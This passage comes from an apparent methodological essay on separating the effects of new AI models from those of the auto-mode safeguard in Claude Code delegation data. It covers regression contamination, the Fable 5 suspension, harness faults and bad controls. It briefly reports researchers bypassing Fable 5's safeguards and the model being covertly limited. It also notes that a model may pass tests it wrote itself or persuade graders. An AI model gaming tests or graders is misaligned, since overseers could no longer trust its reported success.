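- Y_it is the share of user i's sessions in week t that are consequential.
- α_i, γ_t and ε_it are the user effect, the date effect (here for a week) and the remaining variation, as in the regression for pinned users.
- M_it(k) is 1 if week t is k weeks after user i got the new model, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient μ_k is the model's effect after k weeks.
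- S_it(k) is 1 if week t is k weeks after auto mode became user i's default, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient σ_k is the effect of the default after k weeks.

Negative values of k refer to the weeks before an event. The analyst omits the term for the week just before each event (k = −1), which serves as the baseline. Separate terms for each week allow both effects to grow gradually, so the values of μ_k can show an adaptation lag.

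Estimating μ_k requires users who got the model on different dates. If everyone got Opus 5 on 24 July, M_it(3) would equal 1 for every user in the same week, and the regression could not separate μ_3 from that week's date effect. Users pinned to an older version could supply some of the missing variation. If both groups respond to the model in the same way, the date effects absorb that response, and the safeguard estimate does not require μ_k.

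If the groups respond differently to a new model, the safeguard's estimated effect will include part of the model's effect. The regression uses one value of μ_k for all users. If consumer users respond more strongly than others to Opus 5, that value is too low for them and doesn't account for all of their extra delegation. The safeguard terms begin to apply to these same users in mid-August, so the regression attributes part of the excess to the safeguard.

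A simpler regression shows how the leak works. It replaces the weekly safeguard terms with a single variable, equal to 1 once auto mode is the default. Applied to the table above, it compares the last period with the average of the first two:

(3.0 − 2.15) − (2.1 − 1.6) = 0.35 points

Suppose the safeguard's true effect is 0.1 points. Opus 5 raised the consumer share by 0.1 points more than the Enterprise share in the middle period, and by 0.3 points more in the last period, once the delayed response had arrived. The estimate is then

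0.1 + 0.3 − (0.1 / 2) = 0.35

Most of the apparent safeguard effect comes from the difference in how the two groups responded to the model. If Opus 5 had affected both groups equally, its effects would cancel and the estimate would be 0.1. Weekly terms improve the baseline and lower the estimate to 0.3, but they don't remove the 0.2-point difference in delayed responses.

This leak is a general problem in regressions with several treatments. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) showed that even with controls flexible enough to remove other sources of bias, the estimate for one treatment generally includes a mixture of the other treatments' effects. The paper found little contamination when it reanalyzed Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in American schools, but sizeable contamination where differences in effects are correlated with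 people's chances of receiving each treatment. Auto mode's rollout looks more like the second case, because the date the default changes depends on a user's plan, which may also be related to how strongly the user responds to a new model.

The regression above has user and date effects. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) examines regressions of this form and finds that each coefficient can also give negative weight to some of its own treatment's effects, so a safeguard that raises delegation in every group could appear to lower it. Leaving one treatment out of the regression also causes bias, but this can be smaller than the bias with all treatments included. Adding terms for the AI model therefore may not improve the safeguard estimate.

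A proposed alternative estimator avoids the contamination. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) describes two versions, one that rules out delayed effects and one that allows them. Only the second suits a model that users take weeks to explore. But the method still assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the new default. The extra 0.2 points on consumer plans violate this assumption because they would have appeared even if the default had never changed. A better estimator would not remove them.

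### Model responses that arrive with the safeguard

The Cursor study suggested that developers start asking for more complex work four to six weeks after a better model arrives. For Opus 5, that period runs from 21 August to 4 September, one to three weeks after auto mode became the default. A consumer user who first gave an agent a production migration on 28 August could have been responding to either change.

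Later releases repeat the problem. The table applies the same lag to the launch dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Model release | Four to six weeks later | Auto mode's change of default |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 24 July | 21 August to 4 September | Pro, Max and Team, 14 August |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | 29 September to 13 October | Remaining plans and providers, 25–28 September |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | 20 October to 3 November | Most Claude apps, week of 26 October |
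| Sonnet 5.5, 28 September | 26 October to 9 November | Most Claude apps, week of 26 October |

Sonnet 5.5 also came out on the day the default changed for Enterprise. For Enterprise users who relied on Sonnet, the model and the safeguard changed together, so the September change is a poor substitute for the August one.

Waiting for a quieter time would not have helped, because Anthropic released a model at least every six weeks from Opus 4.7 on 16 April to Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On almost any date, some users would still have been adapting to a recent release. Looking only at the first few days after 14 August would exclude much of the delayed response to Opus 5, but it would also miss people who needed time to notice auto mode and learn what it blocks.

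### Checking the estimate

Auto mode's launch in March is the best available example of a safeguard released far from any model release. It came nearly seven weeks after Opus 4.6, five weeks after Sonnet 4.6 and three weeks before Opus 4.7. Team users got access at once, but Pro users had to wait until May, so an analyst could compare the two plans during those three weeks. The delayed response to Sonnet 4.6 might still overlap slightly with this period, since six weeks after its release was 31 March.

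The main weakness is that few people may have used the preview, since developers had to enable it with a command before they could select it. If 5% of Team sessions used auto mode and it raised their consequential share by 1 point, the average for the whole plan would rise by only 0.05 points. Finding no change in March would therefore be weak evidence against a safeguard effect in August.

An analyst can use an earlier release that came without a safeguard change to estimate how differently two groups respond to a new model. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, became the default for both Max subscribers and API accounts, and neither group's permission default changed until August. Suppose the consequential share rises by 0.2 points more on Max than on API accounts between the third and sixth weeks after the release. A similar difference after Opus 5 would account for two-thirds of a 0.3-point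 safeguard estimate. If the share rises equally in both groups, the estimate becomes more credible. Fable 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8, so this check would measure the response to both models. Users may also respond differently to Opus 5.

The coefficients σ_k for negative k, called leads, compare the groups before auto mode became the default. They should be close to zero, because a safeguard can't affect delegation before users have it or expect it. This check should use the weeks before the 7 August announcement, because some users may have changed their behavior when they read it. In the worked example, the consumer share had already risen by 0.1 points more than the Enterprise share before the default changed, a sign that the groups were diverging. The same check for Opus 5 uses the values of μ_k before 24 July.

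Even perfectly flat leads would not rule out bias from the overlap with Opus 5, because the delayed response to the model mostly arrives after the leads end on 14 August. Two groups could follow the same path through June and July and then diverge only because one adapts more strongly to the model. The check with an earlier release is more useful because it covers the weeks in which that divergence would appear.

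**Tasks the safeguard does not cover.** The new default in August did not apply when developers ran Claude Code from a script, with nobody at the keyboard, but these scripted runs used the same models. If their consequential share also rose by 0.2 points more on consumer plans than on Enterprise, the new default could not have caused that difference directly. Subtracting it from the interactive estimate would give 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 points. This works only if the models affect scripted and interactive work similarly. Success with auto mode could also encourage people to write riskier scripts, in which case the subtraction would remove part of the safeguard's effect.

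Some interactive work is useful for the same purpose. The Gusto engineer Vorwerck describes, for example, checks his production work by hand instead of using auto mode. If users like him also delegate more production work after a model release, auto mode's classifier is unlikely to be the direct cause. The researcher has to identify these users from their habits before August, because the new default would change who still checks by hand, and that group's average could shift even if nobody changed how much they delegated.

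On 29 September, some scripted runs on cloud services and with telemetry off began using auto mode by default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 16 October. A response to the default should appear in late September and fade after the reversal, whereas a growing response to better models should continue. But in scripted runs, Manual mode denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it. Completed actions would therefore fall after the reversal even if developers requested the same work, so the analyst should count requests rather than completed actions. Many developers may also not have noticed the change in the 17 days it lasted.

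**The same user in two products.** The October extension lets an analyst compare a subscriber's sessions in the Claude apps with her sessions in Claude Code. Auto mode had been her default in Claude Code since August, and new models such as Opus 5.5 became available to her in both products. If her consequential work rises in the apps in late October but not in Claude Code, a general increase in her trust of Claude models can't explain the difference. But she could have moved a task from one product to the other, so the analyst should also check whether her total across both products rose.

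## When a model is withdrawn or gets worse

Companies release models and safeguards so often that a researcher can rarely find a date when only one of them changed. One exception is when a company suddenly withdraws its best model but leaves the harness alone, so that users keep the same prompts, sandbox and classifier but have a worse agent. Users who had delegated consequential work because the model was good should delegate less of it. If they delegate as much as before, something else must explain it, such as habit, what they learned while they had the better model, or the safeguards.

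### What withdrawal and return can separate

A withdrawal is most useful after a paired release. In the earlier two-by-two example, the paired release raised the share of consequential tasks from 10% to 20%, which gave only the sum of the effects, m + s + i = 10. Suppose the company later withdraws the new model but keeps the safeguard. If users adjust fully, the share falls to 12%, the value for the old model with the safeguard. The 8-point fall equals m + i, so s is 2. Separating m from i would still require data from some users who had the new model without the safeguard.

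Users may not adjust fully, however. The invented figures below show three possible patterns among people who have the safeguard throughout.

| Share of consequential tasks | Before the new model | With it | Withdrawn | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users respond only to capability | 12% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Delegation persists | 12% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Steady growth from other causes | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

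One way to summarize each row is to average the two periods with the model and subtract the period without it. This gives 8 points for the first row, 2 for the second and 0 for the third. Including the period after the model was restored cancels out the steady growth. But the 2 points in the second row understate the model's effect, since delegation rose by 8 points when it arrived. A small drop after a withdrawal means that users didn't need the model to continue delegating, but they may have needed it to start.

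Delegation may persist for several reasons. A developer may have tried a migration and found that the old model can handle that work too. She may also trust the classifier more after watching it stop a mistake. Habit should have a similar effect with or without the safeguard, so if delegation persists only among users who have it, the safeguard is probably helping to sustain the delegation.

Some of the delegation that persists may reflect misplaced trust. Suppose the new model succeeds 95% of the time and the old one 90%, and the safeguard catches half of all errors. Withdrawing the new model lowers the largest loss worth risking from 38 to 18. A developer who still delegates a migration with a possible loss of 30 can now expect to gain 0.9 and lose 1.5. If she hasn't noticed that the old model makes more mistakes, her trust became misplaced when the new model was withdrawn, even though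 she still delegates the same work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 for all customers and keep its other models available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

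The timing was therefore unrelated to what developers were delegating. The dispute was also about misuse by attackers, which gave ordinary developers little reason to trust the agent less with their databases, though the news may have made some users more wary.

Hua used the suspension to test whether a model with higher benchmark scores gets more work done. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, the strongest remaining model. The data came from public GitHub pull requests whose descriptions included Claude Code's credit line with the model's name.

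The treated group contained 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group contained 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua divided the period into four phases and left out the days just after each switch, when a pull request might contain code written with the previous model.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5's share of the treated group's pull requests |
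|---|---|---|
| Before release (P0) | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet available |
| First access (P1) | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspension (P2) | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored (P3) | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8. The shares count only pull requests that credit Claude.

The regression was

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β₀P0_it + β₁P1_it + β₃P3_it + ε_it

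Y_it is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t led to a merge within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The developer and date effects work as in the earlier regressions. Each P term is 1 for the treated group's pull requests in its phase, and the suspension is the baseline. The main estimate is (β₁ + β₃)/2, the same average as in the invented example. A steady trend specific to Fable 5 users would cancel except for about two days' worth, which would remain because the phases are unevenly spaced.

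The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Allowing for a weekly trend in the treated group raised the estimate to 1.6 points. The coefficient β₀ compares two phases without Fable 5, so it should be near zero if the groups' merge rates were otherwise changing by the same amount. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is larger in magnitude than the main estimate, though its interval includes zero.

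Having access to Fable 5 did not always mean using it. Its share was 54 points higher on average in the two phases with access than during the suspension, so Hua divided the 1.4-point effect of access by 0.54. This gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points per pull request that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0).

The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, counting those with and without credit to Claude. The suspension may have affected little of their work, since pull requests naming Fable 5 made up only 14% of the total in the first access phase and 2% after the return. The public record doesn't show which agent, if any, helped with most of the others. When Hua repeated the analysis on all pull requests, the estimate was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3).

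### Five upgrades

Hua also compared developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they moved to a newer model. The main analysis pooled five upgrades, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. (A developer who switched at two upgrades counts twice.)

| Upgrade in 2026 | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
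| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, 16 April | 10.9 points | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, 28 May | 4.9 points | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, 24 July | 10.0 points | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, 22 September | 10.7 points | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, 28 September | 18.1 points | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The pooled change in the merge rate was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This interval is much narrower than the one for the suspension, and it makes an average gain of even half a point unlikely. Merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

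These developers chose when to switch, so the upgrades are weaker evidence about causes than the suspension. The last two upgrades would also be poor tests of delegation, because they overlapped with auto mode becoming the default in late September. The July upgrade doesn't have this problem, since its second week ended before auto mode became the default anywhere.

### Whether developers chose harder tasks

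The merge rate could stay flat even if Fable 5 was a better model than Opus 4.8, if developers gave Fable 5 harder tasks. Hua looked for this change in several rough measures of task difficulty.

In the suspension study, the share of pull requests whose titles marked a new feature fell from 26.9% in the first access phase to 22.5% during the suspension and 20.6% after Fable 5 returned. Over the same three phases, the median description grew from 1,273 characters to 1,506 and then 1,683. Neither trend reversed when the model came back, so both look more like drift than a response to the model.

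Among developers who used both Fable 5 and other models, pull requests naming Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, but the interval ran from 9% fewer to 48% more. Hua considers these size data too noisy to settle the question. Estimates from the upgrades were more precise. Relative to developers who did not switch, those who did wrote descriptions 75 characters shorter (from 199 shorter to 49 longer) and mentioned 0.07 fewer files (from 0.33 fewer to 0.19 more). The share of new features fell by 0.9 percentage points (−3.6 to +1.8).

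Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. As evidence, Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm.

The Cursor study's large rise in complex requests is compatible with Hua's result because the two studies covered different lengths of time. The Cursor study followed developers for eight months and found a lag of four to six weeks. Hua's first access phase lasted three days, the restored phase lasted two weeks, and each upgrade comparison covered one week on the new model. Suppose a better model eventually raises the share of complex tasks by 3 points, and the rise builds evenly over six weeks. The average rise is only 0.25 points during the first week and about 0.1 points during the first three days. If nothing changes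 until the fourth week, both are zero. Hua's result is therefore good evidence only against an immediate change in the kind of work that developers delegate.

The short first phase also limits what we can learn from the withdrawal. Developers who had not yet changed what they delegated had no new habits to reverse when Fable 5 was withdrawn. A suspension after three months of use would have been a much better test.

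### Why merge rates say little about consequential work

Neither analysis measures consequential delegation or the use of safeguards. The developer at the online shop might open a pull request containing the migration script, but the pull request would look the same whether she applied the script to the production database herself or let the agent do it.

Merge rates also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who went on to use it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days. Across six upgrades, 83.8% of the developers who later switched had merged everything they opened in the week before. Hua therefore checked the share merged within one hour, which started at around 75%, and found no change there either.

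A merge is usually the author's own decision. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The merge rate therefore mostly measures whether developers were satisfied with their own results.

Consequential work could change a lot with little effect on this measure. If it made up 2% of pull requests, and developers merged 80% of those and 93% of the rest, doubling its share to 4% would lower the overall merge rate by only about 0.3 points, far too little for either analysis to detect.

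### Safeguards that changed during the study

Auto mode remained available during the suspension. A fix that Anthropic listed for Claude Code indicates that the classifier for Fable 5 sessions ran on an Opus model, so it did not depend on the withdrawn model. But auto mode's rules changed. Anthropic's *Week 25 · June 15–19, 2026* (2026) reports that it began to block commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user had asked for this, and a command that deletes cloud infrastructure unless the user had named the specific system. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) dates the release to 19 June, a week into the suspension. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.192 to v2.1.193 Major Updates* (2026) describes a further change to auto mode on 25 June.

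The new rules could have reduced the number of destructive actions that agents completed just as Fable 5 became unavailable, and the drop would look like a capability effect. Comparing against the control group removes the rules' effect only if both groups used auto mode equally often.

The return phase has more serious problems because Fable 5 came back as a different product. Anthropic had added a classifier to block the bypass that Amazon found, and acknowledged that it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests then went to Opus 4.8. Most subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it separately. Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 on all paid plans through July 19* (2026) then reported an extension. Users may have saved the model for particular tasks, which would change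 the mix of work they gave it. The low share of 26.9% after the return could reflect any of these changes, or developers having grown used to Opus 4.8.

Claude Code changed in the same week, when Sonnet 5 became the default model on several plans. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) also reports that some background agents began to open draft pull requests when they finished, instead of stopping to ask. That could raise the number of pull requests even if users delegated the same work. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) reports that, the following week, auto mode began to ask before certain sweeping file deletions.

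Even the first three days were not entirely stable. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. After complaints, the company promised to make these limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted on 11 June. AI researchers in the treated group may therefore have had a weaker model than they realized.

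### Repeating the design with irreversible actions

A company with telemetry could use Hua's regression to study delegation after another sudden withdrawal. The outcome Y_it would be 1 if a session included an irreversible action that the user asked for. Anthropic could reuse its scores for how explicitly users asked and how severe the harm was, since the severity scale puts reversible actions at the bottom.

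It matters how explicitly the user asked for an action, because a weaker model may attempt more destructive actions that nobody requested while users request fewer. These changes could cancel out in a total count, and only the requested actions measure delegation. The company should grade a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones. It should also grade each request by the harm it could have caused, even if the classifier blocked it or the task went well.

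To hold the safeguard fixed, the analyst would include only people who used the same permission mode before, during and after the withdrawal, and run the regression separately for auto mode and Manual mode users. The interaction would be the difference between the two groups' capability effects. If the classifier's rules changed partway through, as they did in June, the analyst could run the old and new rules on the same recorded actions and count the verdicts that differ.

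In this version of the study, β₀ would still serve as a check, but it would also compare delegation before the better model was introduced with delegation after it was withdrawn. A negative value would mean that some of the increase had persisted, and the control group would show how much of that remaining increase was general growth.

Irreversible actions are rare, so the study would need far more data than Hua had. If 2% of sessions include one, measuring the change between two phases to within 0.25 percentage points requires about 24,000 independent sessions in each phase, even with a perfectly measured control group. Hua's treated group had 6,352 pull requests across all four phases.

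### The quality faults of spring 2026

An agent can also get worse by accident. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the product. Willison (2026) pointed out that the models themselves were not the cause. But a fault in the harness lowers the success rate p in the delegation formula just as a weaker model would.

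| What changed | Dates | Models affected | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort level fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A notice in the product, faster answers, less intelligent work |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning after an hour's idle time | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
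| A new instruction limited the length of the agent's messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter messages, worse code |

These faults are in some ways better evidence than the Fable 5 suspension. Users kept the same model, and no government order gave them a reason to distrust it. They had no public warning of the bug or the length limit, so any early response had to come from experience with the agent. The lower effort level lasted almost five weeks, long enough for many users to change their habits.

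InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the problems in its staff's own use or its tests.

The complaints don't show that a typical user could judge the size of the loss. After the length limit, one of Anthropic's evaluations fell by 3%. Suppose that means the success rate fell from 90% to 87%. With a catch rate of 50%, the largest acceptable loss would fall from 18 to about 13. But someone who delegates 50 tasks would see an average of 6.5 failures instead of 5, a difference she could easily attribute to chance. If she kept delegating the same work during those four days, she might have been relying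 on the safeguard, or she might not have noticed the decline.

The bug that deleted reasoning was probably easier to notice, and it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A researcher could compare what the same user delegated before and after their first affected session, with other users over the same dates as a control. Developers who used Opus 4.6 through another company's agent could provide a second comparison, because the API was unaffected. Total use would be a poor measure of trust, because Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, which could have reduced delegation even if their trust hadn't changed.

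The faults also complicate the comparison of Team and Pro users after auto mode's launch in March. The launch came while the default effort level was still low and two days before the bug appeared. The comparison removes the faults' effect only if they affected both plans equally. Auto mode encourages people to leave a long task running and come back later, so its users may have resumed idle sessions more often and encountered the bug more often. In that case, the bug would make the safeguard's effect on delegation look smaller than it was.

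## Controlling for how often the agent succeeds

Companies rarely withdraw a model, so an analyst may try to remove the capability effect from ordinary usage data by controlling for how often the agent succeeds. If delegation rises among users whose success rate did not change, the increase seems to be due to the safeguard rather than the better model.

But telemetry covers only the tasks that users chose to delegate, so the observed success rate depends on how hard those tasks are as well as on the model. A better model can lead users to attempt harder tasks.

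### A better model with almost the same success rate

Suppose users delegate easy tasks, such as writing documentation, and hard ones, such as production migrations. For simplicity, the hard tasks are also the consequential ones. The figures are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 80% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 65% |
| Share of tasks that are easy | 75% | 25% |
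| Observed success rate | 70% | 72.5% |
| Success rate on the original mix | 70% | 87.5% |

The new model is much better at both kinds of work. On the original mix of tasks, its success rate would be 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 65% = 87.5%, a gain of 17.5 points. But users now delegate mostly hard tasks, so the observed rate is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 65% = 72.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points. If they delegated only hard tasks, the observed rate would fall to 65%.

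The share of hard tasks has risen by 50 points. Suppose the analyst knows from an earlier release that each point of real improvement raises this share by 2 points. The better model then accounts for 35 of the 50 points, and the safeguard accounts for the other 15. An analyst who uses the observed success rate would attribute only 5 points to the model and 45 to the safeguard.

Studying only the users whose success rate did not change makes the problem worse. With the new model, a user's observed rate stays at 70% only if about 83% of her tasks are hard. A user who kept delegating the original mix of tasks would have a rate of 87.5%, so the analyst would exclude her. The remaining users are those whose share of hard tasks rose enough to offset the model's improvement.

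Users base their trust on the results they see, but they see more than their average success rate, so the observed rate is not the right control. For example, a developer can notice that migrations now work 65% of the time instead of 40%, even if her overall rate has barely moved.

### Why the success rate is a bad control

In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The arrow we want to measure runs from the safeguard to the user's choice of tasks. Arrows also run from the model to both the choice of tasks and the observed success rate, so the success rate looks like a useful control.

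Three more arrows point to the observed success rate. One comes from the choice of tasks, because hard tasks fail more often. Another comes from the safeguard, which can block an action the task needs or remove interruptions that would have stalled it. The third comes from the user's skill, which may also affect what she delegates. The analyst would therefore be controlling for a variable that both the safeguard and the outcome affect.

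*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses diagrams like this to show which variables belong in a regression. Controlling for a step between the treatment and the outcome blocks part of the effect. If the treatment and an unmeasured cause of the outcome both affect a variable, controlling for that variable creates an association between them. Controlling for the observed success rate causes both problems, although some variables that a treatment affects are harmless controls.

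Suppose skilled users succeed on 80% of their tasks, and 15% of the tasks they delegate are consequential. For less skilled users, the figures are 70% and 10%. A safeguard removes interruptions and raises everyone's success rate by 10 percentage points, but nobody changes what they delegate. Among users with an 80% success rate, those with the safeguard are less skilled than those without it, so the safeguard appears to lower the share of delegated tasks that are consequential by 5 percentage points.

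If the safeguard instead blocks necessary actions and so lowers everyone's success rate by 10 points, the error changes direction. Among users with a 70% success rate, those with the safeguard are the skilled ones, so the safeguard appears to raise consequential delegation by 5 points.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, call this post-treatment bias and show that it can be of any size and in either direction. They give the example of a randomized civics class meant to increase voting. Students who still have little interest in politics after the class are probably those who were hardest to motivate. Comparing them with uninterested students who did not take the class could make the class appear to reduce voting. Even in three leading political science journals, 35 of 75 articles with experiments made this mistake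 by controlling for or selecting on something that the treatment could have affected.

Controlling for success can still bias the estimate even if a test finds that the safeguard has no effect on success. The test may have too little data to detect an effect, or the safeguard may raise success for some users and lower it for others, with no change on average.

### Using success rates from before the safeguard

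Dropping the control, which is the usual advice, can bias the estimate if users' success rates affect how their delegation grows. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, define a bad control as a variable that matters for how the outcome would have changed without the treatment and that the treatment also changes. They show that including such a variable biases the estimate, and that dropping it generally does too.

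One solution is to control for the agent's success rate before the treatment. For the August 2026 change of default in Claude Code, an analyst could compare Max subscribers and API accounts that had the same success rate in July. The change could not have affected the July rates.

This works if, without the safeguard, users with the same earlier rate would have had similar rates afterwards. That assumption would be doubtful for Pro and API users, whose default models differed that summer. Caetano and colleagues also describe a method that uses other information from before the safeguard, such as users' earlier spending, to predict what their rates would have been without it. They applied their methods to workers who lost their jobs, with occupation as the bad control. The estimated loss of earnings was roughly 30% smaller than when they controlled for occupation directly or left it out.

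Earlier success rates can't separate the safeguard's effect from the new model's if everyone receives both on the same day, because the method still needs a group without the safeguard.

### When a mediation analysis could be justified

A researcher may want to know why a safeguard changes delegation. Auto mode might make users feel protected, or it might let the agent finish more tasks by interrupting it less. Mediation analysis divides an effect into an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable, such as the success rate, and a direct part that does not. Here it would divide the safeguard effect, not the total rise in delegation.

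The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Deng, Wei and Ouyang studied Job Corps, an American training program, in *Difference-in-Differences with a Mediator* (2026). Training had a positive direct effect on short-term earnings, but participants also spent less time working, which masked the direct effect in the total. A safeguard could similarly encourage people to delegate by offering protection, while discouraging them by blocking actions and causing tasks to fail.

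Deng and colleagues need strong assumptions to separate the parts. Users with and without the safeguard must have parallel trends if they would have had the same success rate without it. Nobody can observe that rate for users who received the safeguard. No unmeasured factor may affect both who gets the safeguard and how often they succeed. The safeguard also must not change anything else that affects both success and delegation, even if the researcher can measure it.

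The observed success rate fails this last condition if the safeguard changes how difficult users' tasks are. A mediation analysis would be easier to justify if the researcher measured success on a fixed set of tasks, kept everyone on the same model, and gave users the safeguard on dates unrelated to their plans. Deng and colleagues consider their assumptions plausible when lasting traits determine who is treated, but not when a temporary shock affects everything at once. A deadline, for example, might lead a developer to turn on auto mode and attempt a risky migration on the same afternoon.

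In *Difference-in-Differences for Mediation Analysis Using Double Machine Learning*, Huber and Oberhänsli (2026) instead compare groups defined by the intermediate variable's actual values. Their method doesn't need earlier measurements of that variable. But if the variable were the observed success rate, the groups would differ in the tasks they had chosen, so the original problem could return.

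### What counts as success

The choice of success measure also matters. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used two, judged success and verified success. For judged success, a classifier reads the transcript and decides whether the user succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Verified success also requires at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matches the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

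Success rates differ greatly between the two measures. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28–33% of the time and at least partial success 91–92% of the time. For novices, the figures were 15% and 77%. These comparisons adjust for the type, value and subject of the work, among other things, so a user's skill appears to affect success even on similar tasks. But the classifiers rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that goes well may make the user look more expert.

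Success rates also rose over the seven months of the study, while the estimated value of the average task grew by 27%. If more valuable tasks are harder, success rates would have risen more on a fixed set of tasks.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) also found a link between experience and success in chat conversations. Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and 4 points after further controls for the model, use case and country. If people learn from experience, the observed success rate can rise while the model stays the same. The longer-standing users may also have been better at the work from the start.

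Comparing success rates between models is misleading because a stronger model can have a lower success rate if it is given harder work. In the same report, people on Claude.ai used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks.

Every common measure can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

| Measure | How it could change with a new model or safeguard |
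|---|---|
| Judged success | The new model explains its work more persuasively to the grader |
| Passing tests | The new model writes more of the tests itself, so passing them proves less |
| Commits and pull requests | The harness starts creating them automatically |
| Merges | Users who trust the new model merge its work with less checking |
| Reverts | Recent changes have had less time to cause problems |
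| User approval | Users check less carefully, or auto mode stops asking them |

Comparing models by how often developers revert, or undo, their code changes can make a new model look far better than it is. Suppose developers eventually revert 4% of changes, spread evenly over the eight weeks after each one. If a model came out two weeks ago, its changes are one week old on average, so developers have reverted only about 0.5% of them. The new model looks eight times more reliable than the old one, even though the two are equally good. Counting only reverts within a fixed period, such as seven days after each change, removes this error but misses problems that take longer to appear. Reverting a change also doesn't repair all the damage it did, such as customer records corrupted by a migration.

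A safeguard can lower verified success even when the agent does the same work as before. If auto mode lets a developer leave a task running overnight, she is no longer there to confirm that it worked, so the usage data contains one less sign of success.

### Rare and severe errors

In an average success rate, a badly worded comment and a deleted database count equally as failures. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, but severe errors double from 0.1% of tasks to 0.2%. If an ordinary failure causes 1 unit of damage and a severe one causes 1,000, the total expected damage over 10,000 tasks nearly doubles, from 10,990 units to 20,480, despite the higher success rate.

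Severe errors are also much harder to measure. A researcher needs about 430 independent tasks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in overall success at the usual 5% significance level, and about 23,500 to have the same chance of detecting the change in severe errors.

Some of these errors appear only later. A database migration can pass every test and still cut off part of each customer's address, which nobody notices until a parcel goes missing. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone uses the code after the session. Researchers should therefore report severe errors separately from average success, and grade them by the damage they could cause.

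### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

A fixed-task success rate removes the effect of task choice by measuring the old and new models on the same work. The researcher draws a random sample of each user's tasks from the months before the new model. For each task, she restores the original files and runs both models several times with the same harness and safeguard. She scores every run with the same tests and graders. A task that migrates a production database would run on a copy of it.

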